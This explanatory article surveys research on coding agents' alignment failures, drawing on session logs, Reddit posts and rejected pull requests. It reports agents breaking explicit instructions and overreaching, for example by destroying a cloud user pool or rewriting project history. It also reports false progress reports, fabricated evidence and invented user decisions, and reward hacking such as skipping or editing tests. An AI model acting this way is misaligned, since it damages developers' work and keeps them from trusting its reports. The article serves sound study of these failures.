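# How software developers understand alignment failures in AI coding tools

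## Coding assistants and the meaning of an alignment failure

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to help people write software. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and because source code is text, it can write code too. Some assistants only finish the line a programmer is typing. Others take a request in plain English, search the project, change a dozen files and summarize what they did.

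Developers who use these tools complain of some failures that do not look like ordinary bugs. The assistant may ignore an instruction from a few minutes earlier, rewrite files nobody mentioned, cheat to make a test pass, or report success while the program still crashes. Often the tool seems capable of doing better. A developer may conclude that it has reached the limit of its ability or that it is pursuing the wrong goal, and the two conclusions could lead to different precautions. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the tools work and some clearly defined terms.

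### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands over many steps on its own. It consists of a model and an ordinary program that engineers call the harness. The model can only produce text. The harness sends text to the model and acts on what comes back.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer, and finally the developer's request. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a request to do something, such as run a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to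 the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. The cycle stops when the model replies with a message instead (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for"), and control returns to the developer. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, run the same core loop.

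Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent might do when a developer types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. The agent might run them, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again to see whether the edit worked.

The model that did the work also writes the final report, and the loop Bolin describes has no separate step that compares the report with the files. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. The developer gets back something the model "believes works" and then has to check it.

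A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the prompt grows with every command. When the prompt approaches this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost during compaction, and advises developers to put lasting rules for the agent in an instruction file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

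### What each kind of assistant can damage

How much harm a bad suggestion does depends on who carries it out. An autocomplete tool proposes code and waits. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced OpenAI's first Codex model, Chen and colleagues could still write that the user keeps complete control over editing and accepting the generated code. A version of that model powered GitHub Copilot, according to OpenAI's 2021 web page announcing the paper. The Codex agent of 2025 is a different product with the same name. A chat assistant also returns only text, which the developer must copy into the project. Bad code from either kind of tool can do real damage, but a person has to accept it first.

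An agent can skip that step. Claude Code can run any command the developer could run from the terminal, within the permissions the developer has set. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edits, but it keeps no copy of a database, live website or other remote system that a command may change. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 recorded sessions, quotes one in which an agent altered a cloud service's user pool, which stores customer accounts. The developer, swearing at length, reported that the change had destroyed existing user data. The agent then attempted another change that would have deleted the pool again.

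### Capability failure and alignment failure

An AI coding tool has an alignment failure when it could have done what the developer wanted, and could have inferred what that was, but did something else. If the tool could not have done it however the developer had asked, the failure is one of capability. This distinction comes from research on AI alignment, a field that *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes as concerned more with the objectives of AI systems than with their capabilities.

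The first Codex model showed something close to a pure capability failure. Chen and colleagues asked it to write functions that chain simple operations on a piece of text, such as making it lowercase, then removing every third character, then reversing the order of the words. Each extra operation cut the share of correct answers by a factor of two to three. A human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten, but the model apparently could not. Any claim that a model would have failed however the developer had asked is partly a guess, because nobody can try every possible phrasing.

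An appendix to the same paper gives a test for alignment failures. A model that produces output B when the user would prefer output A is misaligned if it is capable of both producing A and distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, training it a little further or altering its internals, provided the method draws out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. It also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires the first. Because an ability can be latent, a model can fail the test without ever having shown the better behaviour to its user.

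Chen and colleagues applied the test to buggy code. They took 30 programming problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each. These solutions ran but gave wrong answers, for example by counting one item too few. They then gave the model all 158 problems in several versions. One version put three correct solutions to other problems before the task, another put three subtly buggy solutions there, and a third had no examples. Some prompts also included the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

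The model wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The explicit instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it, and the gap was wider in larger models. The model's results after correct examples showed that it could do better, which met the first condition. For the second, the authors assumed that a little further training would easily teach the model to detect the instruction, but they did not run that training. They also considered whether the buggy examples made the model perform worse simply because they were so unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much because the training data came from GitHub, which is full of poor code.

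The experiment tested an older kind of model, which completed single functions and had no tools, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that its definition has "various problems and subtleties". One problem is that developers seldom want only one thing. Someone who prefers correct code also wants it to be short, readable and consistent with the rest of the file, and a model that fails to meet one of these preferences may be serving the others. Such a failure shows misalignment only if the model could have served the preferences better as a whole. This hardly excuses an off-by-one error, which serves none of them, but it matters a good deal when an agent adds error handling that the developer finds excessive.

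Chen and colleagues explained the model's behavior by its training. It had learned to continue text the way similar text on GitHub continues, and a file with mistakes tends to go on having them. The model did what it was trained to do, but the training objective was not what a programmer wants.

### Two places where a goal can go wrong

Goal misspecification means that a stated or trained objective differs from what people want. A coding agent's goal can be misspecified in the developer's prompt or in the training signal that the laboratory used long before.

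Developers mostly write underspecified prompts, which leave open something that matters, so the tool must guess. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more results as the reader scrolls. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, an analysis of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard such gaps as unavoidable, since the point of handing over a task is not having to spell out every step. The pagination case is an alignment failure in the sense above only if something in the project or the conversation showed which kind the developer meant.

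A prompt can also state the wrong goal. One Reddit user, paraphrased in that study, measured a customer support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that anything was fixed. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a check while defeating its purpose. In programming, the check is usually a test, and the crudest way to game it is to mark the test to be skipped.

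In the laboratory, a version of this mistake arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) explains that code suits this method because tests already exist, give the same result every time, and require few resources to run. But a test checks only a few cases. Suppose a function mishandles leap years and the test tries only the year 2024. A line that just returns the expected answer for 2024 gets the same passing score as a proper repair, and if the model produces that special case more often, training will reinforce it. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens during training or results from it.

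Code can often pass a task's tests without solving the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model, Claude Sonnet 4, write patches (proposed code changes) meant to do this. For 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks. Rajan also examined recorded runs that had been used to train a coding agent, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches from these runs, 169 gave a different answer from the project's fix on a case described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 60 of these, or 6.9% of the whole sample, to be wrong fixes, though no person checked its labels. One patch skipped the exact item that the test checked. Another checked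 for the random numbers used in the test and returned stored answers from a table.

Rajan makes no claim about what such data does to a model, but other work bears on the question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it evaluated exploited loopholes in the tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained a small open model on programming tasks that it could game, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Earlier training meant to give the model a good character did not prevent the cheating.

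A developer can write a careful prompt and still get a gamed test, because the model learned the habit in training at the lab. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while mentioning that instruction in their written reasoning. This is better evidence for the second half of the 2021 test than the buggy-code experiment provided, because a model that writes the instruction down has almost certainly registered it.

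A system can become misaligned even when its training signal is correct. Ji and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Their example is a video game agent that learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin usually was, and kept running there after researchers moved the coin. Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking by observing the system's behavior.

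### Instruction violation, overreach and false progress report

Three kinds of behaviour recur in developers' accounts. The terms for them describe what the agent did without assuming a cause. All the examples are from Tang and colleagues.

An instruction violation occurs when the agent breaks an explicit instruction or constraint. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

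An agent overreaches when it acts beyond the task or authority it was given, whether or not anyone had forbidden the action. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent mistook the question for a complaint and changed the document's proportions, although the developer had wanted landscape throughout.

A false progress report is a statement that work is done, tested or correct when it is not. In one case, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it. A report is false in this sense if it doesn't match the program, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive. The agent may have run a check that missed the fault,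 which is perhaps a capability failure, or it may have skipped a check it could easily have run.

Published studies define misalignment differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Tang and colleagues count any breakdown that becomes visible when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back, so their total includes plain programming errors. Mittal and colleagues exclude failures that reflect only limited capability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), an analysis of 547 confirmed failures from public issue trackers, traces the most consequential ones to several causes that arise in ordinary work, including poor instruction following, weak grounding in the project's actual state, and a tendency to prioritize the appearance of success.

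### Where the division strains

Suppose a developer tells the agent at the start of a session to run the tests after every edit, and forty steps later it stops doing so.

Sometimes the developer's instruction is no longer in the model's context. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) varied which instructions survived when an agent's history was compacted. One agent, for example, was told to restore a production service but to wait for the release owner's approval. When the shortened history kept the rules, the violation rate was zero. When it left them out, the rate rose to 87%, and restoring the missing rule prevented the violation on the same task. By the 2021 test, the model was not misaligned, because the harness had removed the rule and the model could no longer tell what the developer wanted. But the developer bought the model and harness as one product, and still sees an agent that broke a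 rule.

At other times, a model stops following a rule that is still in its context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the source of the test-running example, reports that instructions consistently lost influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. A controlled study, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), found that the odds of an agent obeying a rule in its instruction file fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function it wrote. The decline was uneven, and some runs that missed the rule early on occasionally obeyed it later. Models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In an experiment in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 still included the required incident number in every response thirteen turns into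 a debugging session, but 63% of those responses broke a ban on bullet points.

It is not obvious whether the model is unable to follow the rule or disregards it. A well-placed reminder raised the terminal agent's compliance, so the ability was there. The 2021 test counts any ability that a reworded prompt can bring out, which favours calling this an alignment failure. But a model that makes less use of text the further back it appears may be unable, at step forty and without help, to recognise that the rule still applies. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) treats the weakness as one that a stronger model does not remove, which suggests a limit of the technology. Yet one model, Gemma 4 31B, kept to the ban throughout the bullet-point experiment.

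People who read logs professionally also have trouble identifying the cause of a failure. Tang and colleagues separated context loss, where the agent fails to carry an earlier decision forward, from failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Their two human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time. When the cause is unclear, "instruction violation" is the safer label, at least until someone has checked what the model still had in its context.

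### Terms for the developer's side

A mental model is a person's beliefs about what a tool is, what it can do and why it acts as it does. A developer who thinks that the agent keeps everything said in a session will not repeat a rule. In *Position*, which argues for putting people back into coding-agent research, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer and an agent build a shared understanding of a task by modelling each other. The developer's model of the agent can be wrong.

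An attribution is the cause a person assigns to a failure. In the case of the missing database column, one developer might blame a vague request and another might decide that the agent says whatever ends the conversation, and either may be mistaken.

Trust is an attitude towards the tool, while reliance is acting on its output. A developer with a deadline may merge code that they distrust. In 2021, Chen and colleagues warned of over-reliance on suggestions that look correct but do not do what the user intended, a risk they considered greatest for novices. Wang and colleagues describe developers as adjusting their trust each time they verify a piece of work.

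A safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent, catch or undo a failure. Examples include adding a line to an instruction file, denying the agent a permission, running it on an isolated machine, and testing or reading the code it writes.

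## What goes wrong in recorded coding sessions

Some developers publish full records of their work with a coding agent alongside the code. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 public repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their change history). Some sessions came from users of SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The rest came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions that developers recorded with a logging tool called Entire.

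Logs don't capture what developers thought but did not type, so Tang and colleagues count only the failures that a developer visibly corrected or objected to.

### How the researchers found the failures

A language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the reading. It went through each session and wrote up the breakdowns it found, with at least one quotation for each. The researchers instructed it to prioritize precision, even if that meant missing some real failures.

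In a second pass, the model was given only the write-up and the quotations and checked whether the quotations supported the write-up. This pass kept 53.9% of the candidates, or 16,118 episodes. In 35.68% of the discarded cases, the first pass had flagged something the agent supposedly never did, but the agent might have done it through a tool call missing from the chat log. In another 12.96%, the session ended too early to tell. Many of the other discarded cases were based on the model's own standards of good conduct. For example, it had flagged unrequested actions that no developer minded and supposed misunderstandings that the developer never corrected.

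When the researchers removed the list of typical errors from the model's instructions, the share of episodes it kept rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the newly admitted episodes by hand, and 27 were false positives.

A third pass labelled each episode with what the agent did, why, what harm it did and how it ended. Human reviewers judged 93% of sampled episodes genuine and 82% of the labels correct, but only 72% of the cause labels. The researchers also ran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and categorized them similarly. The totals therefore don't depend on the quirks of one model, though both models may well make the same mistakes.

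### Seven kinds of failure

About 30% of the episodes carry more than one symptom label, so the shares below come to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | It tried to change a cloud user pool again after the developer objected that the last change had destroyed data |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Asked for pagination, it built a page that scrolls endlessly |
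| Made a false progress report | 22.58% | It claimed that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | It added a test expecting the year 1961 from a function that returned 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | It blamed the hosting service's settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Overreached | 10.20% | Given a narrow task, it added infrastructure that the developer had not requested |
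| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | It joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell does not accept |

Instruction violations are by far the most common failure. In principle, the label applies only when the developer stated the instruction outright. Tang and colleagues chose the user-pool case to represent the category, but it fits awkwardly because, by their own description, the agent should have *inferred* the constraint once the data loss was plain. Instruction violations and misread intent are probably less distinct than their separate rows suggest.

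False reports often accompany broken instructions. In 27.56% of the false-report episodes, the agent claimed to have met a condition set by the developer when the conversation showed that it had not. False reports and faulty code occur in the same session 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, while instruction violations and faulty code do so only 0.71 times as often. Tang and colleagues conclude that following a developer's rules and writing correct code are separate aspects of an agent's behaviour. If so, an agent that gets better at programming will not necessarily get better at following instructions.

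Faulty code, the category that looks most like a limit of ability, ranks fourth in the table. In the three categories above it, the tool either departed from the developer's request or inaccurately reported what it had done. Whether those are alignment failures depends on their causes, for which there is much less evidence.

### Why the causes remain uncertain

A model assigned the causes of failure, using categories the researchers wrote. Nobody asked these developers why they thought the agent had failed, and their explanations may be quite different.

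The most common label was instruction-following failure (36.49%), followed by cases where the model could not determine a cause (26.85%), underspecified instructions (15.36%), and premature action (11.11%), where the agent started work before looking at enough of the project. Going beyond the requested scope accounted for 9.47% and losing track of earlier context for 4.30%.

The label "instruction-following failure" hardly identifies a cause. The labelling instructions reserve it for cases where the agent did not follow a clear instruction from the developer and no specific mechanism, such as ambiguity or lost context, explains why. Tang and colleagues found direct evidence in the conversation for 94.18% of these labels, but that evidence shows only that the instruction was clear and the agent did not follow it. The agent may have been unable to comply, which would be a capability failure,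 or it may have been able to comply but given the instruction too little weight, which would be an alignment failure. Distinguishing the two would require running the same task again with a different prompt, and a log records only one attempt.

Episodes labeled "cannot determine" have no other cause label, so their share can be added to that of instruction-following failure without counting any episode twice. Together, the two labels cover 63% of the episodes. Except for a few with a second label, these are episodes where a reader can tell from the log that something went wrong, but not by what mechanism.

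One such case began when a developer pasted in build errors that named particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed stale settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. The agent may have searched and missed the files, or it may never have searched. The model marked the cause as undeterminable from the conversation. That label made up 48.17% of the cause labels for false progress reports, the failures most likely to make a developer suspect dishonesty.

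The label closest to a wrong goal is "default-driven override", where an agent follows a habit from its training instead of the developer's stated preference. It was applied to 2.44% of episodes. The true share could be much higher, because the labelling instructions told the model to choose "cannot determine" rather than guess about an agent's training. Some episodes may also have the label without fitting it. The agent that typed a command PowerShell would not accept received it, although the developer had stated no preference in the quoted exchange and the agent may not have checked which system it was on.

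### What the failures cost and who fixed them

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort or some trust in the agent, but the project was not harmed. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, mostly to the code the developer was working on.

Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. Five of the eleven affected systems outside the project, including the cloud service with the lost customer accounts.

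These figures come from failures that a developer caught, usually within a message or two. Tang and colleagues warn against reading them as proof that the agents are safe, since developers dealt with the harm before it could spread. A mistake that nobody notices for a month may do far more damage, and it would not be in the data.

Only 9.33% of the episodes (1,504) end with a visible resolution. People report problems more readily than fixes. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

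The last of those numbers is easy to misinterpret because the dataset includes only failures that drew a correction or objection. It mostly leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and fixed before anyone complained. Malformed commands are a partial exception, because the computer returns an error immediately, and agents corrected 20.21% of the resolved cases themselves. Developers were most likely to step in after overreach, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse.

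Failures also tend to recur. After a session with a failure, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of another, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Difficult projects and demanding developers could explain much of that difference, without any fault carrying over between sessions. Malformed commands recurred most strongly, at about four times the expected rate. That pattern looks more like an unfixed setup problem.

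### Editor, command line and change over time

Developers can use an agent inside a code editor, where they watch each change as it appears, or from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger jobs. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 failures per hundred developer messages in editors and 5.1 on the command line.

Instruction violations made up a larger share of command-line episodes (49.49%) than of editor episodes (32.26%), while faulty code made up a smaller share (8.49% versus 22.89%). When command-line agents did damage, it more often affected the wider project or an outside system, which fits the work people give them, such as deploying a website or calling another company's service.

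These differences can't be attributed to the editor or the command line itself, because the two groups used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions fall later in the period. The researchers did check whether the contrast came from combining two collections. Within SpecStory alone, instruction violations were still more common on the command line, at 44.75%.

The overall failure rate fell by roughly 0.8 episodes per hundred developer messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of this fall may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per message.

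As the total number of failures fell, instruction violations and false progress reports made up a larger share of them, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code made up less. The evidence is stronger for instruction violations, whose share rose by a statistically significant amount in editors and on the command line separately. The share of false reports also rose in both settings, but not significantly in either. Because the total fell, a larger share of instruction violations doesn't necessarily mean that agents break more instructions than they used to.

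Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the shift. A laboratory can reward an agent for code that passes tests, but it has no equally good measure of whether the agent followed a developer's rules or reported honestly. The training signal would then misspecify the goal. The logs provide no test of this explanation, and there could be a more ordinary one: developers who hand over bigger jobs write more rules, so there are more to break.

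### Pushback, interruptions and discarded code

The figures for SWE-chat look much worse. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and 589 users. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

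That is nine times the failure rate Tang and colleagues report for the command line, even though their command-line sessions include an earlier release of the same dataset. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Baumann and colleagues count every message that corrects, rejects or redirects the agent, so a single bug can produce five pushbacks where Tang and colleagues would record one episode. They also count changes of mind. Their instructions to the classifier include "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction, though that message doesn't suggest the agent did anything wrong.

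Baumann and colleagues chose a small model as the classifier, partly because it was cheap to run. On whether a message was pushback at all, it matched the human answer for 79 of 100 test messages. They instructed it to lean towards pushback when a doubtful message contained words such as "undo" or "wrong", which may inflate the count. They advise against taking its labels at face value.

The figure of half of all turns is a fair measure of how much steering occurs, but it poorly reflects how often agents fail. A separate model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50.

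Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent proposes an approach before it edits anything. The call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Many developers evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it edits the code, so these interruptions are closer to precautions than to complaints about damage already done.

Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit (a saved version of the project), up from 44.3% in the April release. Over the same months, the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The two releases therefore describe rather different groups of users and tools, so the increase may not mean that the agents improved. The level of pushback stayed roughly the same from January to September.

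Discarded code is useful evidence because a developer can throw code away without typing anything. Most of it was code that the developer chose not to commit. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Some of that code may have been quick experiments that had served their purpose, so the 40% discard rate is not a failure rate.

Survival was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code and 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent shared the writing. The agents may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have looked less closely. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

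### When maintainers turn the work down

After a coding session, an agent's work often goes to people who never saw the conversation. Agents now submit large numbers of pull requests, which are requests for a project's maintainers to accept a change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them. The rejected ones tended to be larger and to fail more of the projects' automated checks.

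The researchers then drew 600 rejected pull requests to read by hand, of which 562 were still accessible. In 228 of these, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, and 99 failed the project's automated tests or build. Nine were attributed to misalignment, which here means that the agent misunderstood a reviewer's explicit instruction or repeatedly failed to carry it out. In one of these, a reviewer swore at the agent Devin over its claim to have deleted 200 lines.

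Nine of 562 cases is 1.6%, far below the 38.33% of episodes in which Tang and colleagues found a broken instruction, but the two studies examine the work at different stages. The developer who instructed the agent may already have corrected the result before submitting it. A maintainer sees the proposed change but usually not the instructions behind it, and so is unlikely to object that the agent ignored one. A broader definition of alignment failure would also cover some cases in other categories, which include 24 where the maintainers did not want the feature and 19 with incorrect code, a group that includes correct solutions to the wrong problem.

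The larger difficulty is that many rejections come without a clear explanation, so a closed pull request is weak evidence that an agent did anything wrong. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of the rejected requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a stricter rule and attributed a rejection to the agent only where there was an observable sign of technical failure, such as a failing test or a comment that the change did not work. Of 353 rejections, 126 were the agent's fault, 110 had other reasons and 117 remained unexplained.

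### What the logs leave out

Developers may fix small errors themselves without mentioning them. Tang and colleagues rank only the problems developers complained about, and they acknowledge that their data omit these silent repairs and that some kinds of error are missing more often than others. Developers tend to send a message when the tool violates an instruction or makes an unwanted change, but they can correct a wrong variable name in the editor in two seconds. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to instruction violations, than their table suggests.

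Some of the worst sessions may be missing from the data. Entire publishes a log only with a commit, so if a developer throws everything away, no log appears. Baumann and colleagues calculated that their average success score of 73.2 would drop to 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if three in ten were.

Nearly everyone in these datasets works on public code and chose to publish their sessions. About 16% of SWE-chat comes from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. For comparison, Anthropic has analysed usage data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, and *Agentic Coding in the Wild* uses a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026 that covered 3.2 million users. The public logs would be large enough if they were typical, but an agent may fail on a bank's private, poorly documented code in ways that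 it does not on a hobbyist's project.

Results can vary widely depending on where the logs come from. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a model compared what agents told users with the commands they had run and the output they had received, to judge whether the agents had oversold their success. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions it judged and in 5.7% of the research group's own. The two sets involved different tasks and users, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

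The same study gives some idea of how much developers fail to notice, because its judge could flag failures that no developer had complained about. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,600 episodes with a false report, which would affect at most 18% of their sessions if each occurred in a different one. Transluce's rate for SWE-chat is 34.7%, nearly double that. Its definition is wider, since it includes claims that an agent never checked but that may have been true, such as listing a menu link under "verified working" on a page the agent could not open. The researchers also focused on confirming the severe cases, which were 1.8% of sessions, so the 34.7% is less certain than it looks. In one severe case, a planning tool broke and returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent made up the user's decisions and committed them to the project as a record.

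Studies of agents' runs, which don't rely on user complaints, have reported similar results. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that command-line agents claimed success and backed the claim with fake evidence in 26% of their failed runs. In the benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents appeared to complete the task but made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of coding cases, and checking only the end result would have missed these changes.

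*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The share was 50% among conversations with more than one user message, which resemble coding sessions more closely. Programmers have an advantage over most chatbot users because they can see when code does not run, but a security hole usually produces no visible error. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner over the commits in SWE-chat, all of which developers had already accepted. They found 0.47 new security warnings per thousand lines where the agent had written nearly everything, against 0.12 where people had written the code themselves. A third of all the warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build tools, so the gap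 in serious flaws may be smaller.

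## Which failures developers report, remember and notice

Where developers complain about coding agents affects which failures they report. Violations of developers' instructions account for 38% of the failures that Tang and colleagues found in session logs, 13% of those in a study of Reddit posts, and less than 4% of the bugs in a study of public issue trackers. During a session, a developer can type "I told you not to touch that file" in a few seconds. A forum post takes longer and needs an audience, and a bug report is worth writing only if somebody can fix the fault.

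### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, GPT-5.1, identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) in which someone described a specific failure by an agent. Many of these posts described more than one failure, so there were 6,623 failures in total, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups. Almost three quarters of the failure posts came from three communities for users of coding tools: r/ClaudeAI, r/Cursor and r/GithubCopilot.

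| Group | Share of failures | Example from a user's post, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% | Stuck in a loop, the agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent quietly did something else |
| Giving a false account of its work, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | The agent reported finishing its edits, but had left one of 15 files unchanged |
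| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, and the agent began rewriting the text |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar social failures | 6.8% | The agent agreed eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent's reply contained real customers' names and reservation times |
| Specification gaming | 1.9% | The user asked for failing tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped |

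The most common category, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Tang and colleagues have no category for wasted time or money. Perhaps developers stop a stuck agent without typing anything, then complain to others about the bill.

The Reddit data can't show whether developers complain more about an agent's ability or its conduct, because the researchers told the model to ignore posts saying only that an agent was not good or smart enough for the task. The model would exclude a complaint that an agent writes poor database code but include one that it lied about testing the code. This filter depends on how the user described the failure, so the data probably include some capability failures. For example, an agent that repeats the same steps for an hour may be unable to tell that it is stuck.

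To check the model's labels, two researchers labeled 95 posts without seeing the model's labels. Averaged across the categories, 95% of the model's labels were correct (its precision), and it found 66% of the labels the researchers assigned (its recall). Its recall is probably lower in practice, because the model had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts. The other 25 were a random sample, which would contain roughly one failure post if about 3% of all posts describe a failure. The check therefore gives little idea of how many failure posts the model missed entirely.

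The mix of communities also affects the results. The r/ClaudeAI community supplied 28% of all posts but 46% of the failure posts. The figures for r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run models on their own computers, were 30% and 13%. Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to identify kinds of failure, and they warn against reading the shares as estimates of how often each kind happens.

### Complaints about "AI slop"

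Developers also complain about code that other people's agents wrote. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) studied 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The posts came from discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", slang for low-quality material mass-produced with AI.

Much of the anger in these posts is directed at people. The most common theme, in 256 of the 978 labelled posts, was incentives that reward slop, such as employers' cost-cutting and contributors' wish for a busier-looking GitHub profile. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer asked colleagues whether they knew what their own code did, and they didn't. In a follow-up, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), Baltes and co-authors compare the situation to herders overgrazing a shared pasture, because each contributor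 gains from one more submission while the reviewers are left with the extra work.

The second most common theme, in 227 posts, was "AI limitations", which Baltes and colleagues define as poor output caused by what the tool cannot do. Yet they include agents that changed tests so that broken code would pass, and agents that deleted a method they should have repaired. One agent invented external services and wrote stand-ins for them so that the integration appeared to work. Changing a test to accept broken code is specification gaming, and an agent that does it may well have been able to fix the code. Mittal and colleagues removed capability failures from their count, while Baltes and colleagues placed some likely alignment failures under a capability heading. In both studies the researchers decided what counted as a capability failure, so neither shows how developers would make that distinction.

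One commenter did offer a cause, writing that almost all code is mediocre or worse and that language models learn to reproduce it without understanding. Chen and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2021 for a model that continued buggy code with more bugs. Under this explanation, the fault comes from training and could be either a limit of ability or a wrong goal.

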